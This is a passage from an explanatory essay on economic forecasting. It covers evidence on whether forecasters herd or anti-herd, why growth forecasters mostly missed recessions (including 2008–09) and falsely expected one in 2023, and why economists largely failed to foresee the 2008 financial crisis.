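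Clements then applied three tests to SPF forecasts of growth and inflation from 1981 to 2013. The test based on revisions suggested that about 60% of inflation forecasters herded. The test based on outcomes suggested that about half of them anti-herded, and S was above one half for more than 80%. The third test, a version of Gallo and colleagues' regression modified so that noise does not distort it, rarely found either behaviour. Noise would produce this pattern, and Clements concludes that there is little evidence of herding or anti-herding. He adds that the pattern could also arise if forecasters see only unreliable signs of the state of the economy and do not use the consensus, although using it would help them.

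The SPF does not reveal which forecaster gave which answer, so a striking forecast brings the forecaster no publicity. Forecasters should therefore have less reason to exaggerate in the SPF to attract clients. This makes it hard to attribute the high values of S to such exaggeration, unless respondents send the SPF the same figures that they publish under their own names.

Clements's argument also casts doubt on much of the earlier literature. He lists twenty studies, including one of his own. Six of the seven published before 2004 reported some form of herding, and nine of the thirteen published from 2009 onwards reported anti-herding. Forecasters may have changed between the two periods, but the methods also changed, because Bernhardt and his co-authors published their test in 2006. *Do US Macroeconomics Forecasters Exaggerate Their Differences?* (Clements 2014) applied that test and found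 that forecasters usually exaggerated their differences but herded at the shortest horizon.

Tests of currency forecasts also contradict each other. *Herding in the foreign exchange market* (Allayioti and Garratt, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, covers forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar from 1995 to 2024. Most of the forecasters worked for investment banks. When Allayioti and Garratt compared each forecaster with the same month's consensus, revisions suggested herding in 86% of cases, but the share fell to 44% when they used an earlier consensus.

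The date of the consensus matters because forecasters cannot see a survey's average until they have all answered it. Suppose a forecaster is above this month's consensus because her own evidence happened to be too optimistic. When better data arrive, she will lower her forecast, moving it towards an average she may never have seen. Clements proves that in his basic model a test using the same month's consensus will indicate herding even if nobody copies and there is no noise. A test using an older consensus avoids this problem but may miss copying by forecasters who learn the current view from colleagues or the press.

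A test based on outcomes gave different results for the same currency forecasters. The paper's table shows anti-herding in almost half of the cases, herding in fewer than 2% and neither in the rest, although its text puts anti-herding at 31% and herding at 18%. S was above one half for about 77% of forecasters. Allayioti and Garratt attribute the differences between forecasters mainly to noise and differing views, perhaps with some deliberate effort to stand out. Noise is a plausible explanation because, at horizons of up to six months, more than nine in ten forecasters did worse than someone who always predicted no change in the exchange rate.

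*Do forecasters really care about consensus?* (2021) uses an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts that controls what participants learn about the consensus, which removes doubt about what they had seen when they made their forecasts. The study found significant anti-herding, which weakened as inflation fell. It is less clear that the design can separate a deliberate response to the consensus from noise.

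### Evidence from careers

Another approach is to compare forecasters with different amounts to lose. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. This fits the idea that being wrong alone is riskier for a young forecaster. But as Clements points out, Lamont did not test whether anyone gave too much weight to other people's forecasts, so the result could mean either that young forecasters were herding or that older ones were exaggerating.

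*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) provided more direct evidence on the penalties. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true after bold forecasts, even among analysts of equal accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect given these risks. The study covers analysts of company earnings, whose employers can compare them every quarter, so the penalties may be weaker for economists who forecast growth.

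A German survey suggests that concern for reputation may not fully explain why forecasters follow one another. Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf (2009), in *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, studied 453 forecasters who said each month whether they expected share prices to rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months. The survey publishes only the average answer, so no client or employer can use it to judge an individual. Even so, forecasters followed the previous month's average. When it rose by two standard deviations, the probability that a forecaster would predict a rise in US shares went up by about 14 percentage points, from a typical level of 39%. Young forecasters followed the average more closely than older ones.

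The youngest forecasters were thus the most inclined to follow the consensus even where their reputations were not at stake. Rangvid and colleagues think that forecasters follow the average because they expect other investors' opinions to move share prices, whether or not those opinions are well founded. This reason would not apply in the same way to forecasts of growth or inflation. Young forecasters might also have less confidence in their own judgement, or might give the survey the answer they had already given their employer. Any of these would make young and old forecasters differ, even without the fear of blame that Scharfstein and Stein describe.

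The best evidence that an audience changes what experts say comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its interest-rate committee had long recorded its meetings, but most members did not know that staff kept the transcripts. This became public in October 1993, and the Fed then began publishing the transcripts after a five-year delay. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software that sorts speech by topic to compare meetings before and after the change. They expected the least experienced members to react most, because those members had the most to prove.

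Publication led these newer members to prepare better and use more data when they discussed the economy, but also to take less part in the debate over policy and to conform more. Hansen and his co-authors estimate that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. Their results concern what members said in meetings, not forecasts, and members who keep quiet about their doubts may still have them. But the change came from outside and affected everyone at once, so it is much stronger evidence about incentives than a comparison of young and old forecasters.

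### Copying and shared blind spots

None of the statistical tests can detect an error that all forecasters share. Suppose every forecaster relies on the same false assumption, which adds one percentage point to each forecast. The consensus also rises by one point, so each forecast is as far from it as before. The false assumption doesn't change the results of tests based on revisions. S changes little if the error is small. If the error is so large that every forecast proves too high, S is one half, the value for honest forecasters.

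The housing survey shows that forecasters can avoid herding and still mostly err in the same direction. S for the current year's housing starts was 0.63, which indicates anti-herding, yet 80% of the forecasts were too high. Even among the forecasters who were more pessimistic than the consensus, 67% still predicted too many housing starts.

Anti-herding and noise can also make a panel look more independent than it is. Suppose exaggeration or noise accounts for half the variance of the private part of the SPF's errors for growth two quarters ahead. Removing that half would raise the error correlation from 0.84 to about 0.92, and forty forecasters would be worth 1.1 independent ones instead of 1.2. The average forecast would be about as accurate as before, but the forecasters would disagree less.

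The SPF collects forecasts separately and keeps the forecasters' names secret, yet their errors in forecasting growth still have a correlation of about 0.8. Respondents can read the previous survey and each other's public forecasts, so some copying is possible. But their forecasts show so little sign of herding that common information, models and shocks are more likely explanations for most of the correlation.

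## Recessions that forecasters missed or wrongly announced

Growth forecasts matter most when an economy is about to shrink, because a warning gives governments and firms time to prepare. Records of recession forecasts also allow a test of independence that the SPF does not, because they cover dozens of countries and include public institutions as well as private forecasters. If pressure from clients caused the shared errors, officials without clients should make different errors.

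### The record in 63 countries

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 with actual growth. The private forecasts were the averages that Consensus Economics publishes every month or two. The official ones came from the IMF, which issues forecasts each April and October. An and colleagues counted a year as a recession if output fell from the year before, which it did in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%).

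The table shows how many of the 153 recessions each source predicted (that is, forecast growth below zero) and by how many percentage points it overestimated growth in those years. False alarms are forecasts below zero for years in which output did not fall.

| Date of forecast | Predicted: consensus | Predicted: IMF | Overestimate: consensus | Overestimate: IMF | False alarms: consensus | False alarms: IMF |
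|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 8 | 14 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 18 | 11 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 27 | 24 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 33 | 27 |

Growth forecasts for a recession year start at about 3%, close to those for any other year. Forecasters begin to lower them around the middle of the year before, and by October they have cut about one percentage point. By the following April they have cut almost three more and typically expect a recession, but a much milder one than the one under way. Their forecasts catch up with its severity only towards December.

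Of the 153 recessions, 40 happened in 2009, when one financial crisis hit most of the world, so they are not all separate tests. But the record before 2008 is no better. Of the 70 recessions in that period, the consensus had predicted none by April of the year before and only one by October. Loungani and Trehan (2002), in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, reported much the same for an overlapping set of 72 recessions up to 1999. In April of the year before, the consensus forecast was for growth in all but two of them, Russia and Ukraine in 1996.

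### Different employers, the same errors

The private and official forecasts are almost interchangeable. An and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between the two sets of errors, so together the two sources are equivalent to at most 1.05 independent ones. The private consensus was slightly more accurate overall. In October of the year before, it was more accurate than the IMF in 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14 of them.

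A common explanation for missed recessions is that private forecasters have an incentive to be optimistic. Loungani and Trehan quote one of them, Gary Shilling, who said that most economists are paid to be cheerleaders and that "whistle-blowers are unemployable". They reply that private forecasts are no worse than those of international institutions, which are unlikely to have the same incentives. The IMF may have its own reasons for optimism, such as tact towards member governments, but two different pressures would be unlikely to produce such similar errors at every date in the table.

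Some of the similarity may come from copying. The IMF's forecasts are public, and Loungani and Trehan note that the IMF uses the consensus. But common shocks could make the errors just as similar without copying. Either way, a reader learns very little from the IMF's agreement with the banks.

Other official forecasters did no better. In April 2014, Ahir and Loungani reported in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* an extremely high correlation between the consensus and the forecasts of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Sahm (2015) found in *Forecasts of Economic Activity in the Great Recession* that the US central bank's staff were also too optimistic about output in the recession that began in 2007.

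### The recessions of 2008 and 2009

Ahir and Loungani counted 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009. Forecasters, on average, had predicted none of them by September of the preceding year. By September 2009 they knew how severe the downturn was, and they predicted that output would fall in eight countries in 2010, but it fell in only three of those.

The September cut-off makes the record for 2009 look a little worse than it was. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in mid-September 2008, so those forecasts could not take account of most of the panic that followed. That does not excuse the forecasts for the United States in 2008, because the recession there had begun in December 2007. *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* (Loungani and Tamirisa, 2009) shows that forecasters became more optimistic about that year between May and September 2008. In September they expected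 growth of about 1¾%, but output fell slightly.

Misleading data partly explain these errors. In *Forecasting the Downturn of the Great Recession*, Stekler and Talwar (2013) studied economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* and concluded that the figures available at the time did not reflect the true state of the economy. All forecasters use the same official figures, so an error in those figures misleads everyone at once.

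Forecasters may also share a mistaken view of how much damage banking crises do. In advanced economies, Loungani and Tamirisa found an average error of 3.0 points for recessions in the year after a banking crisis, compared with 1.3 points for recessions in general. Ahir and Loungani found that forecasters start cutting their forecasts earlier in such recessions but still greatly underestimate the fall in output in December of the recession year, by which time surprise is a poor explanation for the error. The evidence is thin, though, because Loungani and Tamirisa's sample contained only five banking crises in advanced economies.

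### Why a sensible forecast rarely turns negative

A forecaster can take the risk of recession seriously and still publish a positive number. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that output will fall by 1.5% next year and a 70% chance that it will grow by 2.5%. Her average expectation is

0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.3%.

If she publishes the most likely outcome instead, her forecast is 2.5%. The average falls below zero only when the chance of recession exceeds 62.5%.

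Suppose she is right about the odds and faces the same situation in ten years, three of which turn out to be recessions. She will have predicted none of the three recessions and overestimated growth by 2.8 points in each. She will have underestimated growth by 1.2 points in each of the other seven years, so her errors average zero. Anyone who looked only at the recession years would think her careless and far too optimistic.

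The same problem affects a test that An and colleagues used to find out why forecasters miss recessions. They found that forecasters also missed booms, and took this as some evidence that the cause is a lack of information rather than incentives, since a forecaster who is afraid to sound gloomy has no reason to miss a boom. But if we pick years because growth turned out to be high, any honest forecast for them will tend to look too low.

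Probabilities are a fairer measure of forecasters' record than point forecasts. The *Wall Street Journal* panel put the chance of a US recession at 38% in December 2007, the month one began, according to Joselgina's *US Economists Say "44% Chance of Recession Within a Year"*. SPF respondents estimate the chance that output will fall in the current quarter. From 1968 to early 2014 their estimates averaged 19.5%, while the United States was in recession in 15.9% of quarters, according to a paper on the Philadelphia Fed's website. The average was 60% during recessions and 12% at other times. US forecasters have therefore slightly overestimated the risk in the current quarter, although that is much easier to judge than the risk a year ahead.

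This argument justifies forecasters' failure to predict a fall in output, but not their giving so little warning. If the chance of recession in a normal year is 12%, the forecaster in the example will usually publish a growth forecast of about 2.0%. When the risk rises to 30%, she should cut it to 1.3%. Yet in April of the year before a recession, actual forecasts were close to their usual level. Forecasters either had no useful warning at that point or had one and did not act on it.

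### Silence, slow revision and shared models

Of the 13 recessions that the consensus predicted by April of the year before, eight never came, and in those eight cases growth beat the forecast by 3.4 points on average. Forecasters may keep quiet about recessions they see coming because a false alarm harms their reputation more than a miss, but then their few early announcements should be mostly right. If a false alarm does twice as much harm, for example, a forecaster should announce a recession only when she is more than two-thirds sure of it. Thirteen cases are too few to settle the matter, but they do not suggest that forecasters were waiting until they were sure.

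A different explanation for the poor record, from the economics website Econlib, is that the Federal Reserve would usually prevent a recession if it could predict one, so the recessions that do happen are mostly ones nobody foresaw. This may be true of some mild US recessions, but it applies less well to Greece, Portugal or Spain, which share a central bank with the rest of the euro area and were in recession for several years after 2010. It also cannot explain why forecasts remain too high once a recession is under way.

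Slow revision, also a weakness of the SPF consensus, helps to explain the error that remained in April forecasts. An and colleagues found that when the consensus fell by one point between October and April, it typically fell by a further 0.35 points by the following October. For IMF forecasts, the figure was 0.21 points. In recession years the consensus fell by about 2.8 points between October and April, so a reader who knew this pattern would have lowered the April forecast by about one more point, removing roughly half of the remaining error.

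This calculation somewhat overstates how well a reader could have corrected the forecasts, because the pattern comes from the same years that it corrects. An and colleagues also found that within recession years, a bigger first cut was not reliably followed by a bigger second one. Slow revision explains little of the failure to predict recessions a year ahead, when forecasters had hardly begun to revise.

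Forecasters may also have come to rely on the same models. Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, studied US growth forecasts from 1976 to 2011. The variance of the individual forecasts around their average fell by more than 70%, while the average became less accurate at horizons of 18 to 24 months. They blame herding, by which they mean sharing models as well as copying forecasts. Computer models are easier to pass on than human judgement, and by the early 1990s one leading forecasting firm was openly sharing its own. Economists had also come to agree more about theory.

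If they are right, forecasters lost independence even without looking at each other's numbers. But the sample ends soon after the worst US recession since the 1930s, and forecasters already disagreed much less by then. The growing agreement and the very large error could have coincided without one causing the other.

### The US recession predicted for 2023

In 2022 US forecasters made the opposite mistake. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to reduce inflation, and in June Bove (2022), in *Over two thirds of economists believe a recession is likely to hit*, reported on a survey in which most economists expected a recession in 2023. The *Wall Street Journal*'s panel put the chance of one within 12 months at 63% in October, up from 49% in July, as investingLive (2022) reported. In December, 38 economists whom Bloomberg surveyed gave an average of 70%, according to Fox Business'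 *Is the US economy headed for a recession in 2023?*

Most of them had the same reason. In the October survey, 58.9% of economists thought the Federal Reserve would raise rates too far and weaken the economy unnecessarily, according to EconomicGreenfield's *The October 2022 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2022). Economists increasingly doubted that the Fed could bring inflation down without putting people out of work. They also mentioned high energy prices, the war in Ukraine and weak export markets.

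The SPF panel was more cautious. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Lower Growth and Higher Unemployment Rate* (2022), published in November, shows a median forecast of 0.7% growth for 2023. On average, panel members saw a 31.5% chance that output would be lower in 2023 than in 2022, a real case of the pattern in the example above. They gave growth of 1.5% or more about the same chance, 31.1%.

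For each quarter of 2023, however, the forecasters on average put the chance of a fall in output at between 43% and 50%. They disagreed widely. Of the 30 who answered for the second quarter, four put the chance at 20% or less and three at more than 80%.

Some economists did expect the economy to avoid a recession. Almost a quarter of those in the June survey saw strong consumer spending as the most important protection against one, according to Fortune (2022). Late in the year, Yardeni QuickTakes' *Most Widely Anticipated Recession Ever* predicted a slowdown instead, partly because of what it called "contrarian instincts". Such instincts are a weak reason, because they would apply equally to a recession that everyone predicted correctly. Foster's *Survey* described a poll in which only two experts thought the country could avoid a downturn, and even they put the odds of one at 40%.

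No recession came. Output rose in every quarter of 2023, although the SPF panel's probabilities had implied that it would fall in nearly two of the four. By November, the panel expected growth of 2.4% for the year, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023). Unemployment stayed below 4% that year, without the rise that was supposed to accompany lower inflation.

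A single outcome cannot show that a 63% forecast was unreasonable, since such forecasts should be wrong more than a third of the time. The failures of three or four surveys were also not independent, partly because their panels overlap. Daniil Manaenkov of the University of Michigan, whom the *Wall Street Journal* quoted as doubting that the Federal Reserve could avoid a recession, is also on the SPF's list of participants. More importantly, economists in different surveys relied on the same idea about what it takes to reduce inflation, so their forecasts failed together when that idea proved wrong.

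The episode weakens the claim that forecasters are afraid to announce recessions, although announcing one is less risky when most of their colleagues agree. It also reveals a gap in the international record, because An and colleagues' method would miss this false alarm, the best known in recent US forecasting. The SPF and Bloomberg median growth forecasts for the whole of 2023 were both above zero, so the method would not count either panel as having predicted a recession.

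### The tariffs of April 2025

In February 2025 the SPF panel saw only a 9.7% risk that US output would fall that quarter, the Philadelphia Fed reported. Output fell at an annual rate of 0.5%. AgWest Farm Credit's *Quarterly Economic Update* (2025) attributes the fall largely to firms that rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect. Statisticians subtract imports from total spending to calculate domestic output, because imports are produced abroad.

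President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. In May, the panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) cut its growth forecast for the year by a full point to 1.4% and raised its estimate of the risk that output would fall in the current quarter from 15.4% to 37.0%. The panel warned of a greater risk but did not predict a recession. By July, economists in the *Wall Street Journal* survey expected less damage than they had feared in April, according to InvestmentNews' *Is tariff impact on inflation, recession risk overplayed?* (2025).

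The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) shows that by November the SPF panel expected growth of 1.9% for 2025, halfway between its February and May forecasts. Forecasters had been right in May to lower their February forecast, but they had overestimated the damage. The tariffs changed several times after April, so part of the error may reflect policy changes that nobody could have known about in May.

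No recession had followed by late 2026. The panel's forecast of growth in 2026 rose from 1.8% to 2.5% in the first survey of that year, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals across four measures* (2026) reported that none of four common recession indicators had crossed its threshold on 23 November. A week later, economists in another survey most often said that the next US recession would start in 2029 or later, and that a collapse in spending on AI was its most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). The consultancy Oxford Economics was more worried, warning that risks were growing beneath a booming economy, according to Pringle's *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (2026).

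Internationally, a consensus forecast of growth has offered little reassurance. When the April consensus was for growth in the following year, a recession still came in 11.4% of cases, hardly less than the 11.7% for all years.

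## Why most economists missed the 2008 financial crisis

The recessions of 2008 and 2009, which growth forecasters almost entirely failed to predict, followed a financial crisis that began in the American housing market. House prices there rose quickly until 2006 and then fell by more than a quarter over about six years. Lenders had made many subprime loans (mortgages to people with weak credit records), which banks had bundled into securities and sold around the world. When borrowers stopped paying, nobody could tell which banks and funds would bear the losses. Banks became wary of lending to each other in the summer of 2007, and after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the panic spread to most of the world.

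*What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) explains how mortgage securities worked. A bank divided the payments from a pool of mortgages into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche took roughly the first 3% of losses, and the middle one took the next 15% to 20%. The top tranche lost money only after that, so rating agencies usually considered it very safe. Banks then combined the lower tranches from many pools into a new security, a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into tranches too. The top tranche of a CDO often received a high rating, although it consisted of the risky parts of other securities.

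These ratings relied on an assumption about how correlated the losses would be. Correlation also determines how much a panel of forecasters adds to a single forecaster. Suppose a CDO holds 100 risky tranches, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless, and its top layer loses money only if more than 20 of them do. The chance of that is about one in 50 million if the tranches fail independently, but one in 20 if they all fail together. Failures can coincide because a nationwide fall in house prices affects every mortgage pool at once.

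### What there was to foresee

Someone who "saw the crisis coming" might have foreseen only one of three things: that house prices would fall, that banks and funds could not withstand the fall, or that a panic would break out in 2007 and 2008.

The fall in house prices was the easiest part of the crisis to foresee, because anyone could compare prices with rents or incomes. In June 2005 Joshua Gallin, an economist at the Federal Reserve, told its interest-rate committee that homes might be overvalued by as much as 20%.

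The fragility of the banks was harder to judge because much of the trade in the new securities was private, as was the trade in credit default swaps (CDSs), contracts that insure their owner against a default. By 2007 these contracts covered debts with a face value of nearly $60 trillion. Outsiders could see that the market was growing quickly, but not who would have to pay whom if borrowers defaulted.

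Nobody could have been expected to predict the date of the panic. A bank that relies on short-term loans fails when its lenders lose confidence, and they lose it partly because they expect other lenders to. If everyone had believed a forecast of a run in September, lenders would have withdrawn their money before then and caused the run earlier.

Failing to predict when the crisis would start is a poor reason to criticise economists. If they shared a blind spot, it was most likely the fragility of the banks.

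### The letter to the Queen

Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics on 5 November 2008 and asked about the crisis. The British Academy's *The Global Financial Crisis* (2009) gives her question as "if these things were so large, how come everyone missed them?" The Academy, Britain's national body for the humanities and social sciences, invited 33 economists, officials, bankers, politicians and journalists to discuss the question in June 2009. The economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy summarised the discussion in a letter to the Queen.

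Besley and Hennessy (2009) told Queen Elizabeth II that many people had foreseen the crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. They mentioned repeated warnings from the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, but most people had believed that banks knew what they were doing. One large British bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but such experts mostly studied one part of the business at a time. Besley and Hennessy concluded that everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly, while no authority was responsible for the whole. They called the result "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people".

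The letter is a useful record of what senior people thought in 2009, but it is weak evidence about causes. Besley and Hennessy did not say how many people had foreseen the crisis or how precisely. They blamed "the psychology of herding" without showing that anyone had copied anyone else, and American housing forecasters in those years tended to avoid the consensus. The idea that everyone had done their own job well would also have suited many of those at the discussion. Besley sat on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee at the time, and the guests included the head of the Treasury, a senior Bank of England official and economists from Goldman Sachs and HSBC.

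### Models without banks

Colander, Goldberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of the Economics Profession*, blame the models that most macroeconomists shared. These models usually replaced the whole population with one representative person who understood how the economy worked. Defaults and bank runs cannot happen in a model with only one person, because they require both a borrower and a lender. The modelled economy was stable unless something outside disturbed it, and then it settled down again. Colander and colleagues think the profession neglected and even suppressed the work of Walter Bagehot, Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger on how booms turn into financial crises.

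Colander and colleagues also argue that a shared model can help cause a crisis. Risk models usually take everyone else's behaviour as given. A single fund can limit its losses by selling shares whenever their price falls, but if many funds do this, their sales push the price down further and lead to more sales. In October 1987, automatic selling of this kind turned a small decline in US share prices into a fall of about 20% in a single day. Investors who share a mistaken model can therefore cause an event that it rules out, as well as failing to predict it.

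The Federal Reserve provides some direct evidence that economists missed the crisis partly because of their models. Its main model of the US economy had only a limited financial sector. In September 2007, with the crisis under way, its research director told its policy committee that much of what had happened in financial markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models", according to a summary by Golub and his co-authors on the economics website VoxEU.

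Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, rejects this explanation in *Why the experts failed to foresee the crisis*, a 2011 column in The National. He writes that economists had plenty of models of liquidity shortages, reckless bankers and irrational markets. He also points out that behavioural economists, who ridicule the idea that markets are efficient, did not as a group predict the crisis. Neither did left-leaning economists who distrust free markets. If faith in the standard theory had been the main problem, economists who rejected it should have done much better.

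The two sides are partly talking about different models. Rajan is right that banking specialists had models that could explain a run, but central banks did not use those models to forecast growth and inflation.

Colander and colleagues find it almost inconceivable that the people who designed models for pricing securities were unaware of the models' weaknesses. They think it more likely that these people did not see it as their job to warn the public. They cite two papers, from 2005 and 2006, that mentioned that CDOs might endanger the whole financial system but left governments to deal with the risk. In a longer version of the argument, *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics* (2009), Colander, Föllmer and colleagues add that some of them remember a prominent German adviser who was still stressing the efficiency gains from longer shopping hours as the crisis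 approached.

### Knowledge that nobody put together

Rajan himself thinks the knowledge existed but was scattered. Macroeconomists did not usually follow the work of financial or property economists, and those specialists did not follow theirs. He compares the crisis to a rare disease that only a good general practitioner would recognise. The profession rewarded narrow and careful work, so few economists tried to become generalists.

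George Akerlof, a Nobel laureate, makes a similar argument in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Why Economists Failed to Predict the Financial Crisis*. He blames the rules of academic journals, which make it very hard for economists to write outside their own subfields. He later argued that economists had studied each mechanism behind the crisis separately, but that journals would have rejected a model combining them all as too imprecise. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Why Economists Won’t Help Fix the Economy*, Robert Shiller and his co-author also regret the trend towards specialisation, and hold up John Maynard Keynes as an example of the broader thinking that economists have given up.

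Specialists can all be wrong in the same direction even if they use different data and models. Suppose a macroeconomist knows that house prices may fall by 20% but assumes that banks are sound. She expects less building and consumer spending, and predicts a mild slowdown. A banking economist knows that banks have borrowed heavily against mortgage securities but assumes that house prices will hold up, so he expects no trouble. The average of their forecasts is also reassuring. Only someone who combined what they know about house prices and bank debt could see the danger.

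This explanation does not easily account for large institutions that employed every kind of specialist. The Federal Reserve had around 500 economists and 2,500 staff who supervised banks, but the two groups did not necessarily share their knowledge. Golub and his co-authors found that committee members mentioned the bank supervision division just eight times in their meetings from 1996 to 2007, and that the division's staff rarely attended.

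Rajan also argues that turning points are the hardest thing to forecast, because old relationships break down then. He adds that academics who saw little reward and much risk in forecasting had stopped following current events, so many "simply were not paying attention". He doubts that banks had bought economists' silence, since many economists who had little contact with business were no better at predicting the crisis.

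### Few rewards for criticism

In *The problems of macroeconomics as institutional problems*, Lari (2024) tries to explain why macroeconomists kept relying on models with such obvious gaps by looking at how the discipline is organised. He borrows a standard from the philosopher Helen Longino, who argues that scientists can correct their shared assumptions only if they criticise one another effectively. They need places to publish criticism and rewards for publishing it, and they have to respond to it. They should also encourage dissenting views and avoid leaving important decisions to a small group.

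Lari argues that macroeconomics fell short on all of this. By the 2000s, dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models dominated the field, and economists who used other approaches had trouble getting into the leading journals. Colander told the US Congress that when he asked macroeconomists over drinks why they used DSGE models, they said they thought funding bodies wanted them. Another economist told Congress in 2010 that any story that could not be told in a DSGE model was incoherent. In a prominent journal in 1992, the economist Alan Kirman attacked the assumption of a representative person, but economists who relied on it hardly ever cited him.

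Power is also unusually concentrated in economics. In one comparison that Lari cites, 72% of the elected council members of the American Economic Association came from the top five departments, compared with 12% for the equivalent body in political science and 20% in sociology. Authors in three US postal areas wrote more than 40% of the articles in the top five economics journals between 2000 and 2015, while in five other disciplines the share was between 5% and 15%.

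If Lari is right, career incentives made economists think more alike long before any of them published a forecast. A confidential survey could reveal the private opinions of forecasters who herd, but economists who learned only one kind of model as students may have no other opinion to give, even in private.

A few departments could in principle produce most of the best work and the sharpest arguments, so concentration does not prove that criticism was weak. Lari treats the link with the crisis as a secondary suggestion, because nobody can test how the discipline would have developed under different rules. His account also applies less directly to bank analysts and investors, who did not need the approval of academic journals and had money at stake.

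### Sincere belief and reasonable doubt

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether people in the mortgage business knew that a crash was coming and kept quiet while the profits lasted. They examined the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities. In 2004, 2005 or 2006, a manager who expected a crash could have sold a house, moved to a cheaper one or put off buying. The study compared these managers with lawyers and share analysts who did not specialise in property.

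The average manager neither timed the market nor behaved cautiously. Some groups of managers were especially aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. Cheng and his co-authors conclude in a VoxEU article that the managers were largely unaware of the problem.

People also buy houses to live in, and a manager with a growing family and a large bonus might buy one despite some doubts. Mid-level managers may also have known less than their superiors. Still, they had inside knowledge and a strong personal reason to use it, and they show no sign of having expected a crash. Their belief seems to have been sincere, but not necessarily impartial, since their salaries depended on the boom. Cheng and his co-authors mention wishful thinking and groupthink as ways the boom could have distorted beliefs in finance.

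In *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010), Gerardi, Foote and Willen, economists at regional Federal Reserve banks, argued that this belief was reasonable at the time, even though optimistic forecasts turned out to be badly wrong. Economic theory gives little guidance on the correct level of house prices. Before the crash, some respected economists thought that low interest rates and a shortage of land in popular cities justified high prices, while others saw a bubble. Neither side had evidence that should have convinced the other.

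This is a good defence of those who misjudged house prices, but a weaker one of those who ignored what would happen if prices fell. An earlier paper by Gerardi, Willen and two other economists describes how analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated the losses on subprime mortgages under several scenarios in August 2005. In the worst, which they called a meltdown, house prices fell by 5% a year for three years and investors lost about 17% of the money lent. The analysts understood quite well what falling prices would do to the mortgages, but gave this scenario a probability of only 5%. That may have been an honest estimate, but Lehman still failed to prepare for an outcome it would not survive.

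### Inside the Federal Reserve

The transcripts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee give the best view of how experts reasoned before the crisis. Golub and his co-authors counted how often certain words came up in the committee's meetings from 2003 to 2007. Words related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times per meeting, while subprime mortgages, CDOs and CDSs hardly came up until 2007, when the crisis had begun.

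Word counts alone are weak evidence, since the committee's main task was to set interest rates. Members' comments about housing are more informative. Their longest discussion of housing before the crisis followed reports by five staff members in June 2005. Gallin warned that prices might be too high. Richard Peach, of the New York Fed, thought solid fundamentals could explain them. Glenn Rudebusch, of the San Francisco Fed, said a bubble could lead to a broad financial crisis, and his colleague John Williams countered his concerns with simulations from the Fed's own model.

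The committee members disagreed too. Jack Guynn of the Atlanta Fed reported that his supervisors saw parts of the Florida market as "an accident waiting to happen". William Poole of the St Louis Fed suggested, "just for the hell of it", that property might be too cheap. Susan Bies, a Fed governor, pointed out that adjustable-rate mortgages had grown from 16% to 50% of new loans in a year. She asked who would discipline lenders when they could sell their risky loans to somebody else. But by the end of the second day she too was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and plenty of capital.

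Bies returned to the subject in December 2006, warning that many mortgage securities were riskier than investors had realised. Ben Bernanke, who had become chairman that year, expressed the prevailing view that housing and car production were weak but made up only about 15% of the economy, and that the other 85% was doing well.

It was a mistake to judge the danger by the size of the industry. A building slump does harm roughly in proportion to the number of builders, but mortgage losses can do far more harm if they fall on banks that the whole economy relies on for credit. The committee had discussed a similar danger in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly failed. It had $125 billion of assets and derivative contracts with a face value of well over $1 trillion. The Fed helped arrange a rescue because more than fifteen large institutions were exposed to the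 fund. The Fed's vice-chair asked, "How many more LTCMs are there?" Between 1999 and 2006, members mentioned the fund only twice in their meetings, both times in passing.

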